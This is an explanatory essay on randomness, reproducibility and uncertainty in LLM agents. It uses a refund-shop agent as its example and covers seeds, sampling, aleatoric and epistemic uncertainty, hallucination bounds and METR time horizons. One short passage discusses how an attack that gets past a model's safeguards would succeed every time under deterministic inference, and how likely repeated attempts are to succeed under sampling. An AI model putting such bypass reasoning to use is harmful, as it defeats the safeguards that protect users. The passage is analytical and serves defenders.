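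Developers also do regression testing, which means rerunning old cases after changing a system to check that they haven't broken anything. Suppose a developer has 200 stored requests, and 5% of them normally come out differently from one run to the next. About ten results will change even if the new version is fine, and the developer could miss a real fault among them. With fixed seeds and recorded tool results, any difference must come from the new version. An auditor can use the same records to recompute a disputed refusal and compare it with the company's log. Identical arithmetic can also help keep reinforcement learning stable.

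### What randomness is good for

Sampling helps avoid the repetitive text that greedy decoding can produce. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced for this purpose. It draws only from the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. At a temperature of 1, the refund agent's two most likely actions, "look up the order" and "escalate the case", have a combined probability of 0.839, so with a threshold of 0.8 they form the whole group. The agent can still choose either action, but it can no longer draw an outright denial at that step.

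Randomness also lets a system explore alternatives. A deterministic agent that restarts under identical conditions repeats its mistakes, so its pass@10 is no better than its pass@1. Some reasoning methods sample several solutions and vote among them, which would be pointless if the solutions were identical. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) mentions work by Novikov and colleagues that uses a language model to propose variations in an evolutionary search for new algorithms. Such a search needs variety but doesn't need each variation to appear with a particular probability.

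### The case against deterministic inference

Joshi and colleagues go much further and argue that deterministic inference "kills" abilities that matter in a language model. In their view, a model represents a distribution of possible responses, and a single response per prompt hides most of it. They claim that tests with one deterministic output miss both what a model can do and how easily it fails on reworded prompts. They also claim that under deterministic inference, abilities that appear suddenly as models grow don't show up in scores from greedy decoding, reasoning methods that compare several paths have only one to work with, and safety tests miss rare but dangerous outputs.

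Testing can indeed miss rare outputs. If a sampling agent produces a dangerous response once in 1,000 runs, a single test run will almost certainly miss it, but at 10,000 requests a month the agent will produce about ten such responses. A company that tests at temperature zero and deploys with sampling is testing a different system from the one its customers use.

But this is an argument against relying on one output, and repeatable inference doesn't require that. An evaluator can run a prompt with 1,000 seeds, observe the distribution and still reproduce every response in it. The conflict arises because Joshi and colleagues define bitwise determinism, their strictest kind, to exclude sampling. Batch-invariant kernels make only the arithmetic repeatable, so the decoder can still sample. Methods that compare several reasoning paths can be repeatable too, because each path can have its own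 recorded seed. An evaluator can also try reworded prompts on a greedy system as easily as on a sampling one.

The claim about emerging abilities is harder to judge. For a single choice between a right and a wrong answer, greedy decoding goes from always wrong to always right once the right answer becomes more probable. Greedy scores should therefore make the change look more sudden, though long chains of reasoning may behave differently. The computer-use results also count against a general rule, since two of the three models became more reliable without sampling.

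Joshi and colleagues also warn that if a model is deterministic, an attack that gets past its safeguards once will work every time. Sampling gives only modest protection, because attackers can try again. If an attack works on 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%. Repeatability also helps defenders, who need to reproduce an attack to study it.

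More usefully, Joshi and colleagues distinguish exact repeatability from two weaker goals. Distributional reproducibility means the proportions of different outcomes stay the same even if individual outputs vary. In the refund shop, the share of late-parcel claims that succeed shouldn't depend on how busy the server is. Semantic stability means the meaning or the result stays the same, so a customer might get differently worded replies but always the same decision. Most customers would care far more about semantic stability than identical text. Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repeatability is valuable for debugging, regression tests and some audits.

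### Random choices on request

Some tasks call for a mixed strategy, in which an agent chooses at random with set probabilities so that an opponent can't exploit a pattern. Gu and colleagues asked three Gemini models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, and told them to choose each server with equal probability. They repeated the request 1,024 times for each model. An attacker who has studied the patrol will strike the server it inspects least often and will succeed with probability

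$$1 - \min_i p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inspections that server $i$ receives. A perfectly even patrol holds the attacker to 75%. Against the models, the attacker would have succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time, because each model almost never inspected one of the servers.

Sampling fails here because the decoder picks tokens using the model's own probabilities, which need not match those the task requires. In a reasoning model, the choice may also be fixed in its intermediate text, well before the final answer. When Gu and colleagues turned off the reasoning and asked for a random digit, OLMo3-7B-Think put 69% of its probability on the digit 3. The same model before its later training stages gave no digit more than 14%, so those stages may have made the bias much worse. Even at extreme temperatures, the numbers failed a statistical test, and raising the temperature made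 the models break the required answer format more often.

The models did much better when the prompt included a random number between 0 and 1, because they only had to convert it into a choice with a deterministic calculation. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for choosing evenly among ten digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed the test for the normal distribution.

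Letting a model write code to generate the random number worked less well. The test environment apparently started every run with the same seed, so the code kept returning the same result. Gemini 3 Pro avoided this when prompted to set the seed from the clock, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow the instruction.

Gu and colleagues suggest giving agents an external random number generator that keeps its state between calls. So if the shop wants a person to check a random 5% of refunds, ordinary code should pick which ones. An agent told to choose at random might almost never pick certain kinds of claim, and a dishonest customer could discover which kinds.

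## Which uncertainty is irreducible, and relative to what?

Fixing the seed and the arithmetic removes the differences between runs, but the refund agent can still be uncertain about the shop's rules, what the customer means or where a parcel is. Statisticians and engineers traditionally divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. More information can reduce epistemic uncertainty but supposedly not aleatoric uncertainty.

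### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a drawer holds two bent coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and another that does so 10% of the time. Somebody takes one at random without knowing which it is. The chance of heads on the first toss is 50%. Part of that uncertainty is epistemic, because a few dozen tosses would show which coin it is. The rest is aleatoric, because even a person who knows the coin can't be certain how the next toss will land.

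Machine-learning researchers usually measure the two parts with entropy, $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$, which is zero for a certain outcome and one bit for a fair coin toss. If $Y$ is the next toss, $D$ the tosses so far and $\theta$ the unknown coin, then

$$\underbrace{H(Y \mid D)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid D}\bigl[H(Y \mid \theta)\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\theta \mid D)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

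The aleatoric term is the expected conditional entropy, the uncertainty that would remain on average after learning which coin it is. The epistemic term is the mutual information, the average amount by which learning this would reduce the total uncertainty.

Before the first toss, the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Either coin on its own has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the epistemic part is 0.531 bits. If the first toss lands heads, the probability that this is the heads-favouring coin rises to 90% and the probability of another head to 82%. The total falls to 0.680 bits and the epistemic part to 0.211 bits. Further tosses bring the epistemic part close to zero, but the coin's own 0.469 bits remain.

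### The best possible guess

The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible predictor from the given inputs:

$$\text{Bayes error} = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)\bigr].$$

For each input $x$, the best predictor chooses the most probable answer $y$ and is wrong whenever a different answer occurs. Its error rate is called the Bayes error, which is 10% for someone who knows which bent coin is being tossed.

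The Bayes error depends on which inputs the agent has. Suppose 100 customers report that a parcel never arrived, and 70 of them are right. If their messages all look alike, the agent's best rule is to approve every claim, which makes 30 mistakes. Suppose the agent can also see the courier's scans, which show "delivered" for 27 of the 30 parcels that arrived and, by mistake, for 7 of the 70 that didn't. The best rule is now to refuse the 34 claims with such a scan and approve the other 66, which makes 10 mistakes (7 wrong refusals and 3 wrong approvals). The scans therefore reduce the Bayes error from 30% to 10% for the same parcels and customers.

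Some models can't reach the Bayes error however much data they have. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. The model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". It sees only "out of" in both cases, so it gets half of them wrong on average. A predictor that reads the whole sentence would get them all right.

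Researchers disagree about whether to call this extra error aleatoric. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes one school that does, because unlimited data would not remove the error if the type of model stayed the same. Another school doesn't, because a better type of model would remove it.

### Who draws the line?

Engineers faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatoric if the modeller doesn't. Under this definition, uncertainty about a lost parcel is aleatoric for a developer who can't get the courier's scans and epistemic for one who can.

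Whether an uncertainty is irreducible depends on the question as well as the modeller. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a set of training slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the example of a crack in a weld, whose spread depends on the copper content and the shape of the flaw. An engineer can treat these conditions as random when asking about a randomly chosen spot, but as facts that an inspection could in principle establish when asking about one particular weld. The slides call the terminology a source of "angst" but say that the distinction has been useful in practice.

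A more radical view is that almost nothing is aleatoric. It goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intelligence that knew the position and motion of everything and could compute the future. *Aleatoric Uncertainty Is A Skill Issue*, a deliberately provocative post on the forum LessWrong, applies this to the textbook examples. Coins, dice and thermal noise all obey deterministic laws, so people who call them random are only describing the limits of their measurements. Quantum measurement is the one possible exception, and some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic too. (The moderators delisted the post because a language model had written much of it, but the argument doesn't depend on who typed it.)

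Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, accept this for dice, which are random only relative to a model that doesn't track their motion, but not for radioactive decay, which standard quantum mechanics treats as random by physical law. Readers of the LessWrong post raised a more practical objection. In a gas, tiny errors grow with every collision, and one reader estimated that a prediction would fail after 30 or 40 collisions if it ignored the gravity of one electron moving slightly at the edge of the visible universe. Chaos can also magnify quantum randomness until it affects large objects, possibly a tossed coin.

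These objections are valid physics, but most of the refund agent's uncertainty doesn't come from colliding atoms. Anyone with the seed can compute the decoder's draws exactly, much as Laplace imagined, and the courier may already know where the parcel is.

### Definitions that don't agree

Machine-learning papers variously define aleatoric uncertainty as the noise in the data, as whatever would remain after unlimited data, and as the first term in the entropy formula. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) points out that these are different quantities. For example, when the task is to estimate the bias of a fair coin from repeated tosses, each toss adds one bit of entropy to the data, but the uncertainty about the bias tends towards zero.

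They also show that the terms in the formula only estimate what more data would do. Suppose the drawer holds a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Before any toss, the chance of heads is 70% and the total entropy is about 0.88 bits. The formula splits this into an aleatoric part of 0.73 bits, which is the average entropy of the two coins, and an epistemic part of 0.15 bits. But neither coin has that average entropy. If the coin is the fair one, further tosses will raise the total from 0.88 bits to 1, so a developer who expected a reduction of 0.15 bits would see an increase.

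Epistemic uncertainty has the same problem. Kirchhof and colleagues imagine a learner that has ruled out everything except a coin that always lands heads and a coin that always lands tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of remaining models. The usual estimates may also fail to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they ranked the inputs in nearly the same order.

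### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot reduce

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty can contradict the standard definition. The proof uses an example with two regions. In region 0, every label is a fair coin flip. In region 1, every label equals a hidden bit $J$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes. All the training data come from region 0, and the task is to predict a label in region 1.

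In the refund shop, region 0 could be domestic orders and region 1 overseas orders. An unknown rule either approves every overseas claim or refuses every one. A single overseas decision is enough to identify the rule, but even a million domestic records provide no information about it.

The total uncertainty about an overseas claim is 1 bit. Knowing $J$ would remove all of it, so the aleatoric term is zero and the mutual information is 1 bit, however many domestic records there are. The measure therefore classes all of the uncertainty as epistemic. But epistemic uncertainty is commonly defined as the part that disappears with more training data, and this part never does, so that definition would class it as aleatoric.

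Young resolves the contradiction by asking where the additional data come from, which gives three categories:

| Kind of uncertainty | What reduces it | Example in the refund shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aleatoric | Nothing, even for someone who knows every hidden quantity in the model | Clerks who know the rule but apply it correctly only 90% of the time |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data from the same source | The share of domestic claims that are false |
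| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Data from a different source | The rule for overseas orders |

If the overseas clerks apply their rule only 90% of the time, the problem is the same as the one with the two bent coins, except that all the recorded tosses are of some other coin. The aleatoric uncertainty is 0.469 bits and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.531 bits. Young proves that ten observations from region 1 would reduce the epistemic part to less than 0.01 bits, while no number from region 0 would change it.

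A small share of overseas records among the domestic ones would eventually resolve the uncertainty, but the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to that share. If one record in 10,000 is from overseas, a shop with 7,800 records has a 46% chance of having no overseas records.

New data can even increase the epistemic term. Suppose two fair coins lie under separate cups and a sensor reports only whether they match. Before the report, an observer who looked at the first coin would learn nothing about the second, but after the report the observer could work out the second from the first. The total uncertainty about the second coin is still 1 bit, but all of it has moved from the aleatoric term to the epistemic one.

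Young argues against defending the usual definition by letting "more data" include data from anywhere, because this abandons the definition as people use it. Some systems request more samples wherever epistemic uncertainty looks high, and researchers check their estimators by confirming that the estimate shrinks as the dataset grows. Both practices assume more data of the same kind.

The counterexample is extreme because it rules out any similarity between the regions. A real model would generalise from domestic orders to overseas ones, rightly or wrongly. Young also acknowledges that others had already distinguished the source of an uncertainty from its reducibility. The counterexample doesn't refute Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition, since a modeller who can telephone the overseas office can reduce the uncertainty. But the proof does show that a developer can't assume that collecting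 more of the same kind of data will reduce epistemic uncertainty.

### Could enough training data remove every error?

A model that has perfectly learned error-free training data can still get questions about facts that the data don't contain. The missing mass is the probability that a fact drawn from the same source as the training data is missing from those data.

Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but Alan Turing found that it can be estimated by the share of records whose fact appears exactly once. If one record is removed at random, its fact will be missing from the rest only if it appeared once. That share is therefore close to the chance that the next record contains a new fact, which is the missing mass. If a training text gives people's birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those mentions are the only mention of that person's birthday, the missing mass is about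 20%.

Kalai and Vempala (2024) connected this to hallucination, the production of plausible but false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, restate their result. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{missing mass} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{200K}{|U|},$$

where $K$ is the largest possible number of facts and $|U|$ is the number of possible statements absent from the training data. Being calibrated here means that the probabilities the model gives to groups of statements match how often those statements occur in the source. A calibrated model must give unseen statements about 20% of its probability in total, because that is how often they occur. If it can't tell which of them are true, nearly all of the 20% will go to false ones, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones.

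The result needs strong assumptions. Facts must be rare among possible statements, and given the training data, all unseen statements must be equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. The framework also defines a fact as any statement the source could produce, so even a true statement counts as a hallucination if it could never appear in the source.

### Facts that appear once

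Kalai and colleagues extended the bound to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They use the model as a test of whether a statement is valid, accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. They show that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the error rate of this test. If nothing in the data distinguishes a true birthday from a false one, the test must often fail and the model must often produce false birthdays.

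For facts of this kind, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{w} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - m.$$

Here $s$ is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once, $w$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), $N$ is the number of examples, and $m$ measures miscalibration at a single probability threshold. With $s = 20\%$ and 100 million examples, the two middle terms are 0.5% and 1.5%, so a perfectly calibrated model must err on at least 18% of questions. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to 7.7%, and with 10,000 the formula gives no guaranteed minimum. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated method can keep the error rate to about 20.1% in the 100-million case, so the lower bound there is close to the best achievable rate.

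The theorem assumes that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. This describes birthdays fairly well, but not spelling or arithmetic, where a model can learn a pattern. The theorem also assumes that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. Users who ask mainly about obscure subjects should expect more errors than average.

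Sampling can expose such a gap in knowledge. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Fixing the seed would have made it repeat one of the wrong dates.

Missing mass also depends on what the system can look up. The delivery date of a particular order is as arbitrary as a birthday, and no model could recall it from training. When the refund agent looks up the date, the answer enters its context, and the assumption that nothing distinguishes the right answer from the wrong ones no longer holds.

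### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu and colleagues (2024) claim, on the basis of computability theory, that hallucination is inevitable in language models. Bowen Xu (2025) summarises and criticises their theorem in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*. Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination and construct a world whose correct answers contradict the model's outputs. Every language model makes infinitely many errors in such a world. Bowen Xu objects that real inputs and outputs have a limited length, so there are only finitely many of them. The theorem also allows only one correct answer to each question, so "I don't know" counts as an error.

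Infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. Suppose that half of the questions users ask have length 1, a quarter have length 2, an eighth have length 3, and so on. A model that fails on every question longer than 20 makes mistakes on infinitely many questions, but only about one in a million of the questions users ask is that long. According to Bowen Xu, Suzuki and colleagues proved a general result of this kind: with enough good data and suitable algorithms, the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero. The theorem of Xu and colleagues is about whether errors exist, so the two results don't conflict.

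Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been through the first stage of training and nothing more. That stage rewards a model for matching the distribution of its training text, which tends to make it calibrated. A system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated in the sense of the theorem, but its users wouldn't mind that. Later training can also move a model away from calibration, as happened with GPT-4 after reinforcement learning. (Kalai and colleagues blame the hallucinations that survive this training largely on tests that reward guessing over abstention.)

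The database shows that a system can avoid errors, but it is a very limited language model because it can't go beyond its records. Bowen Xu points out that people want a machine that has learned $1+1=2$ and $x \times 2 = x + x$ to work out $1 \times 2$ without having seen the answer. Any system that can do this can also make errors.

Das and Srivastava make that trade-off precise by saying that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. Since they assume the training data are all true, a model that hallucinates must also innovate. They prove that the converse nearly always holds, so they call innovation an "almost characterization" of hallucination. Suppose there are at most a million facts and a trillion unseen statements. A model that gives 10% of its probability to unseen statements will then, with 99% probability, give at least 9.999% to false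 ones.

Their proof doesn't need the assumption of equal expected frequencies, but it still assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That assumption fails where language models are most useful. A model that has never seen "14159 + 26535 = 40694" can still justifiably assign it a higher probability than the same sum with a different total. The theorem applies when there is no basis for such a preference, as with birthdays.

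Das and Srivastava tested a looser version of the idea by training very simple language models on 2,350 customer reviews. A human and four language models then judged whether each new text could be a review, and the share of failures rose and fell with the innovation rate. The result is encouraging, but sounding like a review is a weak test of truth, and Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

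They also conclude that more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination once a model innovates. This is true at any given rate of innovation, but a larger body of text may lower that rate by leaving fewer facts unseen. If the source never changed, collecting more text from it could make the missing mass very small. The refund shop's source does change, because new orders arrive every day and sometimes there is a new policy. Bowen Xu argues that hallucination is inevitable for this reason, since no finite experience guarantees that old patterns will hold in an open world. His argument seems correct, but it applies equally to people and doesn't establish how often the errors will occur.

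### Unclear requests

A customer who bought two jumpers writes, "I want my money back for the jumper." Nothing in the message or the order history shows which one she means. If both are equally likely, even the best possible predictor is wrong half the time. By the usual test this uncertainty is aleatoric, because a better model or a larger training set wouldn't help, although the agent can still ask her which jumper she means.

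*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts) applies Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's argument to such conversations. The uncertainty is epistemic while the chatbot can still ask a useful question and becomes aleatoric when it stops asking. If it later generates another useful question, the uncertainty becomes epistemic again. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the two labels are of little use for conversational agents, and that researchers should study how a system detects missing information and when it should ask for it. This is the better approach for the jumper. Clarified instructions helped computer-use agents for a similar reason, although the researchers supplied the missing details in advance.

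### Training the same model twice

Training usually starts from random numbers and takes the examples in a random order, so two models trained on the same data can differ. For example, only one might handle split deliveries correctly. Rerunning the refund agent never reveals this variation, because every run uses the same trained model. The shop could notice it only if the provider trained the model again.

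Haußmann and colleagues classify training variability as epistemic because better optimisation or combining several models can reduce it. A developer could also make training repeatable, with some trade-offs, but that would only preserve one of the possible models and wouldn't show that it is the best one.

Developers often train several copies of a model with different seeds, called an ensemble, and use the disagreement among them to measure epistemic uncertainty. Young shows how this can fail. In the overseas example, well-trained copies could all give approval a probability of 50%, so the measure would be zero while a full bit of uncertainty remained. In another idealised case, where each copy fits a fixed dataset exactly, the variance among the copies is proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting numbers. Doubling that scale quadruples the apparent uncertainty, even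 though the data are the same.

### Irreducible at what price?

A claim that some uncertainty is irreducible is incomplete unless it specifies the model, the information available and the budget for getting more. The trigram model's errors are irreducible only for a model limited to two words of context. The 30% error on lost parcels is irreducible only if the system has no information beyond the customers' messages, and a single database query may supply a fact missing from the training data.

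The budget matters even when everyone knows how to get the information. With the courier's scans, the agent makes 20 fewer mistakes per 100 claims. If a wrong decision costs the shop £15 on average, the scans are worth up to £3 per claim. If the courier charges £1 per claim, the uncertainty is worth reducing. If it charges £5, it makes sense for the shop to keep making 30 mistakes per 100 claims, even though the scans would prevent 20 of them.

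## How does uncertainty grow over a long-running task?

An agent that takes 20 steps has 20 opportunities to go wrong, and each step depends on earlier ones. Multiplying the steps' chances of success gives a first estimate of how often the whole task succeeds. This estimate can be too low, because agents sometimes repair their mistakes, or too high, because an early mistake sometimes causes later ones.

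### How one token changes a whole run

Hydari and Iqbal write the agent's loop in symbols. At round $r$ the state $S_r$ includes the user's goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved material, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. It leads to the model's output $Y_r$, the action $A_r$, the observation $O_r$ and then the next state:

$$S_r \to Y_r \to A_r \to O_r \to S_{r+1}.$$

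Suppose two runs of the refund agent start from the same complaint about order A173 and begin writing a tool call in the same way. The decoder then draws the token that begins "lookup_order" in one run and the token that begins "escalate_case" in the other. The rest of the call follows from that token, so the first run fills in the order number and the second gives "refund dispute" as its reason. The first agent gets a database record showing that the parcel is still in transit, while the second gets a ticket number from the support queue. By the next round, the two contexts differ in their facts as well as their wording, and one agent is considering a refund while the other is waiting for a person.

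Some differences between runs disappear as the task continues. If one run looks up the customer before the order and another does the reverse, both soon have the same facts and may well reach the same decision.

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, show how to add up the uncertainty of a run. They use entropy, among other measures, and the entropies of successive events add:

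$$U(\text{trajectory}) = U(\text{request}) + \sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl[U(A_i \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}) + U(O_i \mid A_i, E_i)\bigr].$$

Here $E_i$ is the record of the conversation and the state of the database after turn $i$. No term can be negative, so the total never falls as the run gets longer. At a temperature of 1, the refund agent's choice among four actions has an entropy of 1.39 bits. Twenty such choices add up to 27.8 bits, as much uncertainty as a choice among over 200 million equally likely trajectories.

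If every run ends in either a refund or a refusal, the uncertainty about the result can't exceed 1 bit, however long the run. It may even shrink along the way. Oh and colleagues point out that an agent that is uncertain early on should ask a question or look something up, and the answer then makes the right decision clearer. So a shop can't tell whether its agent is unreliable just from seeing it take a different path every time.

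### Compounding errors

In the simplest model of a long task, every step has the same probability $p$ of being right, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The probability of success after $n$ steps is then $p^n$. If each of the refund agent's steps is right 99.9% of the time, a 20-step request succeeds with probability $0.999^{20}$, or 98.0%. That is about 198 failures in 10,000 requests. A 200-step task would succeed only 82% of the time.

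Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps at which the success rate falls to $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An agent that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, it has an even chance of completing a task ten times as long, at 693 steps. The gain in accuracy is less than one percentage point, which would be easy to miss in a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

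Each assumption can fail. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, it will fail on about 20 requests in 10,000 instead of 198. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a study by the research organisation METR, examined a sample of failed runs and found that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked. The agents still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback. For example, the refund agent would learn at once that a payment had been rejected, but it might never learn that it had paid the wrong amount.

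Errors may also cluster. The refund agent takes 200,000 steps a month, so an error rate of 0.1% means 200 errors a month. If misreading a policy at one step usually causes three more errors in the same request, those 200 errors fall on about 50 requests. Fewer customers are affected than if errors were independent, but their cases may go more seriously wrong.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared the model with 10,664 trajectories from tasks of varying length. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, geometric decay, the shape that $p^n$ gives, fitted better than either a straight line or a threshold. In the others, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to some length and then collapsed. A developer who had tested such an agent only on short tasks would have had no warning. The decay also depended almost as much on the kind of task as on the model, so the shop can't take its value of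 $p$ from someone else's test. (None of the three candidate shapes has an error rate that falls during a task, so the comparison couldn't have detected one.)

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's mistakes make further mistakes more likely. They designed a task that needs no planning and no knowledge from training. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. Each turn, it receives one word and has to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. It must answer without writing out any reasoning.

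They tried seven models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. (A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number, even when the total was already wrong.)

The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy on turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than on turn 1, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. A plausible reason is that training teaches a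 model to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely.

Using larger models solved only the problem of length. Very large ones such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they too got worse as errors filled the history.

Self-conditioning can't explain why the models failed to complete long runs without a mistake, because until the first mistake the history contains no errors to imitate. If one error ruins the task, nothing that happens afterwards affects the success rate. Self-conditioning does harm in tasks where an error could have been repaired, or where five errors are worse than one, and most work done by agents is of this kind. An agent that has misread one parcel's status can still resolve the case correctly, provided the misreading doesn't make another more likely.

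The effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate on turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For models without reasoning, deleting old turns from the context helped, while telling them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem. The refund agent's developer could try deleting old turns, but some of those turns will contain facts the agent needs.

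Reasoning also helped models do longer calculations in a single turn. The large models that answered directly couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once. GPT-5 with reasoning added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. These results come from 2025 models on an artificial task. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks, but they describe it as an observation about current models that further training might change.

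### The half-life of an agent

Most real tasks don't divide into equal steps. METR instead measures a task's length by the time a person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. METR's original set had 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning.

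Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the results. He assumed a constant hazard rate, which means that an agent that hasn't failed yet always has the same chance of failing in the next minute of human working time. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a sample:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T}.$$

The half-life $T$ is the same thing as the 50% horizon. Ord's example is an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, which has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 gives

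$$t_{80} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\,T \approx 0.32\,T,$$

so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From that, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR estimated 15. Ord reasonably attributed the difference to noise.

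Claude Opus 4.5 is a harder test of the half-life model. METR gave it a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks, from which the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR's figure was 27 minutes. METR reads both horizons off a single fitted curve, so the two figures amount to one estimate of how steeply success declines with task length. For Opus 4.5, success declines much more gradually than the half-life model predicts, so Opus 4.5 does worse than predicted on short tasks and better on long ones.

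Kwa and colleagues found an error in the same direction among the models they tested, which makes the one model's curve less likely to be a fluke. Their 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, whereas a half-life would make them about three times shorter.

### Do hazard rates fall during a task?

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he reports that another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, $k$:

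$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^k}.$$

At $k = 1$ this is the half-life model. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on when $k$ is below 1, and rises when $k$ is above 1. Every AI model had a $k$ significantly below 1, typically around 0.6. The people who had attempted METR's tasks had a $k$ of about 0.37.

With $k = 0.6$, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 drops from 93 minutes to 44. With the human value of $k$, it would be 14. The actual horizon is between the two, at 27 minutes. Ord had expected the model's $k$ to be closer to the human value, but the fitted value was much like that of other agents. He finds this puzzling and suggests that the data for any single model may be too noisy.

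The Weibull curve describes how success varies between tasks of different lengths, so it doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Ord had already noted in 2025 that a mix of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours, with a constant hazard rate in each. The combined success rate reaches 80% at 40 minutes and 50% at about 3 hours, a ratio of 0.22 instead of the 0.32 that a single constant hazard rate would give. The ratio is lower because the hard tasks account for most of the early failures, and the successes at greater lengths come mainly from the easy ones.

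METR's tasks seem to be mixed in this way. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs of a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%. The time a task takes a human evidently leaves out much of what makes it hard for a model.

Zhao proves that the kind of curve METR fits cannot show that hazard rates fall within a task. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.5, the curve could have come from falling, constant or rising hazard rates, given a suitable mixture of tasks.

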